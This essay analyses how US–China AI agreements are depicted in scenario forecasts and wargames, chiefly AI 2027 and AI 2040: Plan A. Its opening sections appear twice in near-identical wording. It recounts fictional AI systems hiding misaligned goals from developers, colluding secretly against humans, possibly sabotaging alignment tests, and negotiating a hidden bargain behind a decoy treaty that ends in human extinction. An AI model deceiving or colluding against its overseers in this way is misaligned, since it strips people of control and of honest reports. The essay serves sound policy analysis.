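# International AI agreements in published scenario forecasts and strategic wargames

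## What are AI scenarios and wargames, and what can they show about a future agreement?

AI scenarios are written accounts of how artificial intelligence might develop and what companies and governments might do about it. In AI wargames, players act out similar developments, taking the roles of presidents, party leaders and company executives and deciding what to do as events unfold. Forecasters, research institutes and government offices have produced many of both since 2023. Several depict an international agreement on AI, usually between the United States and China. In some, the two powers agree to slow down together, while in others the country that is ahead sets rules to stop dangerous AI from spreading. No treaty of either sort exists, so imagined ones are the nearest substitute for study. How much readers can learn from one depends a good deal on the kind of work it appears in.

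### The kinds of work

A scenario forecast is a story about the future, with dates, that its authors present as plausible or likely. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival as AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, heads the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit behind the scenario. The group wrote for a broad public, and millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance, according to an interview announcement, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

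Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It also predicts a course of events, but it is an essay rather than a story. Aschenbrenner wrote it for Americans in the AI industry and in government, and he explains his reasons as he goes, so readers can dispute them one at a time.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. It is a recommendation scenario, a dated story of what the group thinks should happen, which they call "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release on 9 July. Scott Alexander, who rewrote much of *AI 2027* and contributed less to the new work, explains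 the rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026): America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America. In any *Plan A* deal, therefore, only China's part is a guess about behaviour, because America's part is assumed. Alexander mentions policymakers in Washington as intended readers, though one commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspected that much of the piece was too "out there" to persuade them.

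Foresight scenarios come in sets. Each set combines critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly and could go either way, into contrasting futures that officials can use to test a policy. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 for policymakers across the British government, updates the set with six uncertainties, including global cooperation. It leaves out anything the UK government might do, because that is what policymakers are supposed to test. It also does not estimate how likely each future is. The team chose the five futures for their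 variety, so if nations cooperate more in one than in the other four, a reader cannot infer a one-in-five chance of cooperation.

The last kind is the tabletop exercise, a discussion-based wargame in which people play governments, companies or other actors in an imagined series of events. Examples include Intelligence Rising, a game about rival AI developers, and exercises by RAND, an American policy research institute. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project reports more than 30 runs of its own four-hour exercise, with players including AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. The main advantage over a written story is that no single author decides what both sides do, although the players are still not the leaders they represent.

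### Why governments might want an agreement

A government may fear losing the race to build the most powerful AI and ending up at the mercy of the winner. It may also fear that nobody will win because the AI systems will escape human control. In the most extreme future that GO-Science describes, the United States and China neglect safety in an arms race, and the resulting AI systems have hidden goals and considerable control over critical systems.

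Discussions of the race constantly refer to compute and leads. Compute is the AI chips available to a country or company and the calculations those chips can perform. A lead is how far one side's AI is ahead of its rival's, usually measured in months. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in 2026, and its best company is about six months behind the best American one.

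A six-month lead can matter because of a possible intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this with a multiplier on the speed at which researchers improve algorithms. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half of such progress in one week. The text of *AI 2027* that Manuel, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted with Kokotajlo's permission includes an extreme example in which ordinary human research halves the cost of training a given AI every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, though only for some weeks or months, until diminishing returns set in. If anything like this is possible, a six-month lead during an intelligence explosion could be worth decades of ordinary progress. Without such acceleration, the situations in these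 scenarios would be much less urgent.

A government that holds both fears might be glad to slow down if its rival did the same. Its choice depends partly on how likely it thinks the rival is to keep its word. Suppose it scores the outcomes like this (the numbers are invented for illustration): 4 if both sides slow down, 3 if it races while the rival holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the rival races. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps its word, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2. Slowing down is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. Two governments with these preferences would both want the deal, but both will race if each sees only a 50% chance that the other will keep its word.

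Racing alone might instead be worth 5, because the government believes that winning would settle the contest for good. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*, so the government does better by racing however much it trusts the other side. People who worry about breakout have this situation in mind. Breakout means leaving or cheating on an agreement to gain a decisive advantage before others can respond. A country might, for example, sign a limit on AI training and then go on training in a hidden data centre.

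The usual answer is verification, which means checking that the other parties keep the agreement. Inspectors might count the chips in a data centre and monitor what the chips compute, roughly as in *Plan A*. With the first set of scores, verification only has to reassure each side that the other is complying. With the second, it must also expose cheating early enough for the other side to catch up or retaliate, so that racing alone is no longer worthwhile. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI treaty could hold is about which set of scores the leaders in Washington and Beijing have in mind.

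A nonproliferation regime is a set of rules under which those who have a dangerous technology stop it from spreading to others, without having to slow down together themselves. The most familiar example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which five powers kept their weapons, while the other members promised not to build any and accepted inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI regime on this model would preserve the leader's advantage, so it appeals to people who expect their own country to lead.

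### How the authors of *AI 2027* worked

How much the treaty in *AI 2027* can show about a future agreement depends on how the scenario was written. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present day and wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, asking themselves each time "what would happen next". When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and began again, and they did this repeatedly. They were not aiming for any particular ending, and the one they reached was a race that ends badly. They then wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome.

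The two branches are therefore different sorts of evidence. The group reached the racing ending by writing what seemed plausible to them at each step. For the hopeful branch, they started with the sort of outcome they wanted and looked for a route to it. If they found one they could believe in, that is some evidence that the outcome is possible, but it doesn't show that events would tend that way.

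Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, supplied independent estimates on timelines and revenue. Wargames and outside readers also informed the text. The group reports more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people on the *About Us* page, but about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people on the home page of *AI 2027*. The group also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

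This process is more careful than most speculation about AI, but it has two limits that bear on treaties. First, the wargames are not an independent check on the scenario, since the same group, the AI Futures Project, designed them. The exercise it now offers also opens in the scenario's own April 2027, just after China has stolen the leading American AI. Second, the scenario's diplomacy comes after that point, which the group chose because it is the last moment in the story that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". According to the text that Manuel reposted, the forecast up to 2026 could rely on extrapolating trends in compute, algorithms and test scores, but from 2027 on, when AI begins to speed up AI research, the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than described.

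The other limit is the track record. Kokotajlo's colleagues say his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, aged remarkably well. They are interested parties, and even if they are right, someone who is good at predicting what AI can do may not be good at predicting what a Chinese leader will sign.

### Why a detailed story persuades

Adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely to come true, even though it can make the forecast easier to believe. For example, a forecast that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty by 2030 is more likely to come true than a forecast that China will steal an American AI system, that a crisis will follow, and that the two countries will then sign an AI treaty by 2030. The second sounds more convincing to many people because it explains why the treaty happens, but the first would also be correct if the treaty came about in any other way.

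In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave the name "conjunction fallacy" to the mistake of judging a claim more likely when a detail is added to it. In their most famous example, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second.

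In another experiment, in July 1982, they questioned 115 participants at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. Each group saw only one statement, so nobody can have taken the shorter one to mean "suspension but no invasion", as the forum essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out.

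Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is if its cause occurs than how likely both are to occur, and that the first, higher estimate raises the second. They quote Pooh-Bah in *The Mikado*, who says that corroborative detail gives "artistic verisimilitude" to an unconvincing narrative. Alexander's rewriting made *AI 2027* much more readable, but there is no reason to think it made the events more probable.

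The fallacy lies in reading a detailed story as likelier than its parts, not in writing one, so it is not a fair objection to scenarios in general. An accurate account of future events would also look very improbable if it were written out in full beforehand. And an agreement could come about in many ways that nobody has described, so a treaty is more likely than any one story about how it happens.

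Tversky and Kahneman have a further warning, however, which I think matters more here than the famous one.

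## What are AI scenarios and wargames, and what can they show about a future agreement?

AI scenarios are written accounts of how artificial intelligence might develop and how companies and governments might respond. In AI wargames, players take the roles of presidents, party leaders and company executives and decide how to act as events unfold. Forecasters, research institutes and government offices have produced many of both since 2023. Several depict an international agreement on AI, usually between the United States and China. In some, the two countries agree to slow down together, while in others the country that is ahead sets rules to stop dangerous AI from spreading. No treaty of either kind exists, so imagined ones are the closest substitute available for study. How much anyone can learn from an imagined treaty depends largely on the kind of work it appears in.

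### The kinds of work

A scenario forecast is a dated story of the future that its authors present as plausible or likely. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025 and follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival as AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, heads the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that wrote the scenario for a broad public. According to an interview announcement, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people read it, including US Vice President Vance.

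In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay written for Americans in the AI industry and government. It also predicts a course of events, but as an argument rather than a story. Aschenbrenner gives his reasons as he goes, so readers can dispute them one at a time.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A* (Axios, *First look*, 2026). It is a recommendation scenario, a dated story of what the group thinks should happen, and the group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country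 behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America. America's side of any deal is therefore an assumption, and only China's side is a guess about behaviour. Alexander mentions policymakers in Washington as intended readers, though one commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspected that much of the piece was too "out there" to persuade them.

Foresight scenarios are sets of contrasting futures against which officials can test a policy. Foresight teams build them by combining critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly and could go either way. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed a first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. It started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible and incoherent ones, and experts voted for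 the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June for policymakers across the British government, updates the set with six uncertainties, including global cooperation. It leaves out anything the UK government might do, because that is what users are meant to test. It also does not estimate how likely each future is. The team chose the five futures for their variety, so if nations cooperate more in one than in the other four, a reader cannot infer a one-in-five chance of cooperation.

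A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based wargame in which people play governments, companies or other actors through an imagined course of events. Examples include Intelligence Rising, a game about rival AI developers, and exercises by RAND, an American policy research institute. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project reports more than 30 runs of its own four-hour exercise, with players including AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. The main advantage of such a game over a written story is that no single author decides what both sides do, although the players are not the leaders they represent.

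### Why governments might want an agreement

A government may fear that it will lose the race to build the most powerful AI and end up at the mercy of the winner. It may also fear that nobody will win because humans will lose control of the AI systems. In the most extreme future GO-Science describes, the United States and China neglect safety in an arms race, and the resulting AI systems have hidden goals and considerable control over critical systems.

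Discussions of the race constantly refer to compute and leads. Compute is the AI chips available to a country or company, and the calculations those chips can perform. A lead is how far one side's AI is ahead of its rival's, usually measured in months. In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in 2026, and its best company is about six months behind the best American one.

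A six-month lead can matter because of a possible intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this acceleration with a multiplier on the speed at which researchers improve algorithms. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half of such progress in one week. They also work through an extreme case, in the text of *AI 2027* that Manuel, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted with Kokotajlo's permission. If ordinary human research halves the cost of training a given AI every year, then with a multiplier of 100 the cost would halve every 3.65 days, though only for some weeks or months, until diminishing returns set in. If anything like this is possible, a six-month lead during such a period could equal many years of ordinary progress. Much of the urgency in these scenarios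 depends on that possibility.

A government that holds both fears might be glad to slow down if its rival did the same. Its choice depends partly on how likely it thinks the rival is to keep its word. To use invented numbers, suppose it scores the outcomes 4 if both sides slow down, 3 if it races while the rival holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the rival races. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps its word, slowing down has an average score of 4*p*, and racing has an average score of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is therefore the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. Two governments with these preferences would both want the deal, but both would race if each saw only a 50% chance that the other would keep its word.

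If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the government believes that winning would settle the contest for good, and the other values stay the same, then racing is worth 3*p* + 2. That is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*, so racing is the better choice however much the government trusts the other side. People who worry about breakout have this situation in mind. Breakout means leaving or cheating on an agreement to gain a decisive advantage before others can respond. For example, a country might sign a limit on AI training and then go on training in a hidden data centre.

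The usual safeguard against cheating is verification, in which each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. Inspectors might count the chips in a data centre and monitor what they compute, roughly as in *Plan A*. If both governments most want mutual restraint, verification only has to reassure them that the other is complying. If either would rather win alone, verification must expose cheating early enough for the other side to catch up or retaliate, so that racing alone is no longer worthwhile. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI treaty could hold is about which of these outcomes the leaders in Washington and Beijing would prefer.

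Some agreements don't require rivals to slow down together. A nonproliferation regime, for example, is a set of rules under which those who have a dangerous technology stop it from spreading to others. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five powers keep their weapons, while the other members promise not to build any and accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI regime on this model would leave the leader's advantage in place, so it appeals to people who expect their own country to lead.

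### How the authors of *AI 2027* worked

How much the diplomacy in *AI 2027* can show about a future agreement depends on how the scenario was written. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present day and wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, asking each time "what would happen next". When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and began again, and they did this many times. They were not trying to reach any particular ending, and the one they arrived at was a race that ends badly. They then wrote another branch from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome.

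The group wrote the racing ending by following what seemed plausible to them. For the hopeful ending, they started with the kind of outcome they wanted and looked for a way to reach it. They found one they could believe in, which is some evidence that such an outcome is possible, but does not show that it is likely.

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The forecasting group FutureSearch supplied independent estimates on timelines and revenue. Wargames and outside readers also informed the text. The *About Us* page lists more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people, but the home page lists about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people. The team also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

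The scenario was prepared with far more care than most speculation about AI, but the wargames are not an independent check on it, because the same group ran them. The exercise that the AI Futures Project now offers starts in the scenario's April 2027, when China has already stolen a copy of the leading American AI. The group chose that starting point because it is the last period in the story that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction", and the diplomacy comes later. In the text that Manuel reposted, the group says it could extrapolate trends in compute, algorithms and test scores up to 2026. From 2027 on, when AI begins to speed up AI research in earnest, it thinks the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than the scenario describes.

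They also point to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which they think has aged remarkably well. They have an interest in that verdict, and even if it is right, someone who is good at predicting what AI can do is not necessarily good at predicting which agreements a Chinese leader will sign.

### Why a detailed story persuades

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe, even though it also makes the story less likely to be true. Suppose one person predicts that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty by 2030. Another predicts that China will steal an American AI system, that a crisis will follow, and that the two countries will then sign an AI treaty by 2030. Many people would find the second prediction more convincing because it explains why the treaty happens. But the first is more likely, because it comes true whenever the second does and would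 also come true if the countries signed a treaty without the theft or the crisis.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave the name "conjunction fallacy" to the mistake of ranking the longer claim as more likely. Their most famous example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

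In another experiment, in July 1982, they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. The forum essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody can have taken the shorter statement to mean "suspension but no invasion", because each group saw only one statement.

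Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is if its cause occurs than how likely both are to occur, and that the first, higher figure raises their estimate of the second. They quote Pooh-Bah in *The Mikado*, who says that corroborative detail lends "artistic verisimilitude" to an unconvincing narrative. Alexander's rewriting of *AI 2027* presumably won it many readers, but there is no reason to think it made the events it describes more probable.

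The fallacy is a mistake readers make when they treat a detailed story as more likely than its parts, so it is not a fair objection to writing scenarios. Whatever actually happens would also look very improbable if someone described it in full beforehand. And an agreement could come about in many ways that nobody has described, so a treaty is more likely than any one story about it.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who use scenarios to judge probabilities think an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan's success, is more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. This bias may matter more for treaties than the Linda problem does. A working treaty needs talks, a signature, inspections and years of compliance, one after another, and each step can look likely in a written scenario. The treaty could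 also collapse in many ways, each of which seems far-fetched.

### What the stories are good for

Even so, Tversky and Kahneman grant that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. Kokotajlo and colleagues claim little more for *AI 2027*. On its home page, they call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They still think it is worth attempting, for the same reason that the US military games out conflicts over Taiwan, because working out a complete picture helps people notice questions and connections they had not considered.

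Much of the benefit of writing a scenario about an agreement comes from dating every event, because this helps the writer see whether the sequence is coherent. Alexander reports, for instance, that the technology for monitoring data centres under *Plan A* would take one to two years to get ready. If an intelligence explosion were six months away when the talks began, a treaty that relied on this technology would come too late, however willing the two governments were.

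A story written out in full also lets outsiders see which assumptions it depends on and which options it leaves out. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *Plan A*, one reader objected that the plan only works if American political leaders have adopted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028. The reader also asked why the US government, once it was that alarmed, would not take over the AI companies, and doubted that a deal with China was possible while the companies stayed in private hands.

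## How do the United States and China reach a treaty in AI 2027?

Kokotajlo and colleagues tell one story up to October 2027 and then give it two endings, a race and a slowdown. The United States and China sign a treaty in both, in July 2028 in the slowdown and in 2029 in the race. All earlier attempts by human diplomats fail. By the time of the treaty, both countries have AI systems far more capable than any human, and those systems work out the terms.

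### Before the story splits

In August 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain has AI that makes its research 25 times faster. The AI at its Chinese rival, DeepCent, makes research 10 times faster, and DeepCent is two months behind. China has 10% of the world's AI compute, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies combined, and new American export restrictions on chips make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink. China's one advantage is that nearly all of its compute goes to a single project.

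American officials spend that month planning what to do if they lose their lead. One plan would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to give OpenBrain its American competitors' data centres. The Pentagon also plans attacks on Chinese data centres. Meanwhile, diplomats study what an arms control treaty for AI might look like. They ask whether the two countries could avoid nuclear war if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, and whether they could halt research together if someone found evidence of an AI going rogue. Large data centres are hard to hide and nuclear treaties offer a model for monitoring, but the administration would rather widen its lead.

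Chinese officials agree about how much is at stake, but China is losing. Some officials want to steal American AI again, while others want to move against Taiwan, where TSMC still produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also has an obvious interest in a treaty, but its "overtures to US diplomats lead nowhere". Kokotajlo and colleagues mention these overtures in half a sentence and do not specify what China offers.

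In September OpenBrain finishes Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 hides from its developers that its goals differ from the ones they tried to give it. OpenBrain's safety researchers notice worrying signs but cannot prove that Agent-4 is misaligned. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The US government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee, through which officials and company executives manage OpenBrain together.

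The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers want to stop. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up a two-month lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The people in the room consider both options extreme and unlikely. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to stop in the other.

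### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests rather than OpenBrain's. By November 2027, DeepCent is three months behind. China's General Secretary understands that the United States could soon use AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their arguments about misalignment. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and most of the American public supports talks. The President nods when OpenBrain's leaders ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues.

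This President would rather win alone than slow down together with China, so better inspections would do little to change his mind. He is also wrong about who is winning, since Agent-5 does not work for him. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future, and he turns down the pause only weeks before that chance ends.

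Over the following year, politicians and generals on both sides come to depend on their AI systems for advice. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, and it and Agent-5 secretly agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each AI then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both countries let AI run special economic zones full of new factories, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Some of this capacity goes into drones, missiles and interceptors.

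In 2029, after much debate, with AI assisting both governments, the two countries agree to end the arms buildup and use AI peacefully. The AI systems propose the central provision, which is that each country will replace its AI with a shared successor, Consensus-1. The two AI systems will design Consensus-1 together, and its goal will be the success of America, China and everyone else. Under international monitoring, the United States ceremonially replaces all its chips that run Agent-5, and China does the same with the chips that run its AI.

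The monitoring succeeds in getting both sides to replace their chips. But Consensus-1 has inherited the goals of the two misaligned AI systems, which preferred a compromise to a war with each other, and it now has no rival. For about a year it provides cures for most diseases and ends poverty and the arms race, and people trust it more and more, but in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone.

### The slowdown ending

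In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to reassess. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside safety researchers, who find enough evidence of deception to shut Agent-4 down. The company then trains Safer-1, an AI whose reasoning people can read. Research slows sharply, because Safer-1 multiplies its pace by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By December 2027, OpenBrain has lost its lead, and the two companies' systems are about equally capable.

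To protect the American position, the President carries out the plan from August in a milder form. The heads of the five next-largest American AI projects agree to merge their projects into OpenBrain in exchange for a share of the power, and the government has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. The remaining American compute is too scattered or too important elsewhere to add. AI systems now do all the AI research in both countries, so a brilliant Chinese researcher can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. China expects to fall behind for good. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one.

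In December, diplomats discuss whether to do nothing, go to war, pause AI development, merge their countries' research into one international project, or set up an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both countries have been working on ways to enforce an agreement, and their engineers think these could work. But neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that technology can guarantee the other's honesty. They end up doing nothing. The United States tightens its export controls and requires all chips to have hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features that report or restrict how and where a chip is used.

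This explanation for the stalemate is rather weak. A government prepared to fight for a slowdown would presumably accept some embarrassment to get one peacefully, so most of the reluctance must be on the American side, which would fit what happens next.

In January 2028 OpenBrain produces Safer-2, which is aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended. DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, but it cannot stop to fix this properly without falling further behind. It picks one of the many quick fixes that experts are offering because it seems good to everyone present, and this choice matters more than anything Chinese diplomats do.

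By February OpenBrain is ahead again, with a research multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. The President asks the latest American system, Safer-3, for advice. According to Safer-3, America can hold back and let China overtake it, race for overwhelming superiority and risk a nuclear war, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. A deal could also allow more time for caution, which Safer-3 predicts would lower the remaining risk of losing control of its successors. After consulting his advisers and the committee, the President chooses to race. He reasons that China may not go to war, and that if it does, there will probably be time to make a deal before the war turns nuclear.

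In the slowdown ending, the President hears the case for an agreement from a trustworthy AI, the best adviser in the world, and turns it down. He makes much the same choice as the President in the race ending, even though he is in a stronger position than in November 2027 and has been explicitly warned about nuclear war.

Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 with Safer-4. Some of OpenBrain's safety researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind. In June the two governments hold a summit. Some of the Americans wear earpieces connected to Safer-4, while the Chinese consult DeepCent-2 on laptops. The American diplomats say that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and that they can prove it if China gives them access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Chinese leaders suspect a trick. The Americans then offer tests that China can run in its own data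 centres. DeepCent-2 passes, the Americans suggest that it may have sabotaged the tests, and the talks get no further.

The American warning is true, but the Chinese delegation has no good way to verify it. The United States is an adversary asking for access to China's most valuable military asset, on the advice of an American AI. When China runs the tests, the results are reassuring, as it had hoped. It refuses the request, as even a less suspicious government might well have done.

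### The decoy treaty

In July 2028, DeepCent-2 makes Safer-4 an offer without telling its Chinese overseers. It admits that it is misaligned and doesn't care about China. It wants power, compute and the resources to pursue its own research forever. The two systems divide the rights to resources in space roughly according to their strength, with most going to Safer-4. DeepCent-2 is content to leave Earth to Safer-4, and in exchange for a few more percent of the resources in space, it will even let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet.

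The two AI systems also write a second agreement for the public, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call a "decoy". On paper, it gives America and China practically everything they want. DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the decoy, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. Both governments accept the treaty because the AI systems make a strong case that each side can verify it, the pace of progress makes people uneasy, and the public wants a deal. The American Vice President trails badly in the presidential race in March, leads by five points by September, and wins easily in November.

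The two AI systems enforce the public treaty and their private bargain by the same means. They jointly design an AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding duty is to enforce the terms, and no later order or retraining can change that duty. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Factories in both countries start making these chips in August 2028, and both sides replace their old chips in stages on the same timetable, starting with the most important. By October the new chips are a significant minority. Once they are a large majority, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own machines in a civil war.

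In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that anyone who can align a superintelligence with a company's rules can also align it with a treaty. The two governments would then need no goodwill towards each other, but would still have to check that the replacement was happening. Neither would gain much from a hidden data centre, because most of its own infrastructure would be under orders to find it. In the appendix's example, a country that broke the treaty when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already obeyed the treaty, as well as all of its rival's.

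If the two countries are equally strong, one that breaks the treaty when 30% has been replaced has 70 units of strength against 130, which gives it good reason to comply. In the scenario, however, they are unequal. Suppose that compute is a rough measure of strength and that OpenBrain still has its fivefold advantage, so that America has 50 units and China 10. If America broke the treaty at 30%, it would have 35 units against 25 (its own 15 replaced units plus China's 10). America would lose its advantage only after the replacement passed 40%, whereas China would be outmatched from the start. A shared timetable therefore protects the weaker country much less than it seems to, at least in the first few months.

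The American government has no need to break the treaty. In February 2028 the President chose to win outright, and the treaty lets him do so without a war. Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the Communist Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then elections. The two superintelligences had been planning this for years. Other countries go through something similar, and most of the world joins a federal government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

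### The same treaty twice

In both endings of AI 2027, the United States and China ratify a treaty that neither government could have designed or can fully check, and people celebrate or at least welcome the peace. The treaty's public terms and mechanisms are much the same in both, so an ordinary citizen would find it hard to tell from the news which ending was under way. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, but the American AI is aligned in one of them, and this difference determines whether the treaty leads to human extinction or to prosperity under American leadership.

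The American AI is aligned because of the committee's vote in October 2027 and the safety work that followed. These were American decisions, made without any agreement with China. The July 2028 treaty may well prevent a war, but it doesn't make AI safer. It comes three months after superintelligence, and development continues afterwards. The "slowdown" in the ending's name is a pause at one American company. *AI 2027* contains no negotiated slowdown, although China asks for one in both endings.

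AI 2027 also contains no treaty that both governments would still want if they knew everything about it. In the race ending, the AI systems deceive everyone. In the slowdown ending, the White House knows about the private bargain, but the Chinese leaders learn of it only when their government falls. Consensus-1 removes the need for the two governments to trust each other, but each still has to trust the AI that negotiates for it, so a government cannot safely sign unless it can test its own AI independently.

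Even for Americans, the better ending leaves open who will hold power in the long run. The Oversight Committee, a group of ten to twenty executives and officials, controls the AI systems and through them nearly all the hard power in the country. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly return this power to democratic institutions or keep it indefinitely.

### What the authors and their critics think of the endings

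Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending. They prefer the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but they reject many of the other decisions in both branches. The slowdown ending is their best guess at how humanity could "muddle through", given much luck, intense safety research and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and they concede that its technical assumptions are optimistic. They published it partly because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be aiming for something similar, and they wanted the companies to write down what success would look like. In *Plan A*, as quoted by Axios, they recommend "an international deal between all major world powers". No government in either ending of *AI 2027* achieves anything like this.

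The later chapters depend on guesses about the strategy of AI systems more capable than any human, which the group compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland defended working out a specific hypothesis even when it is unlikely. A bargain over the resources of space is one such hypothesis, and its terms are not a forecast in the same sense as the compute figures for 2026.

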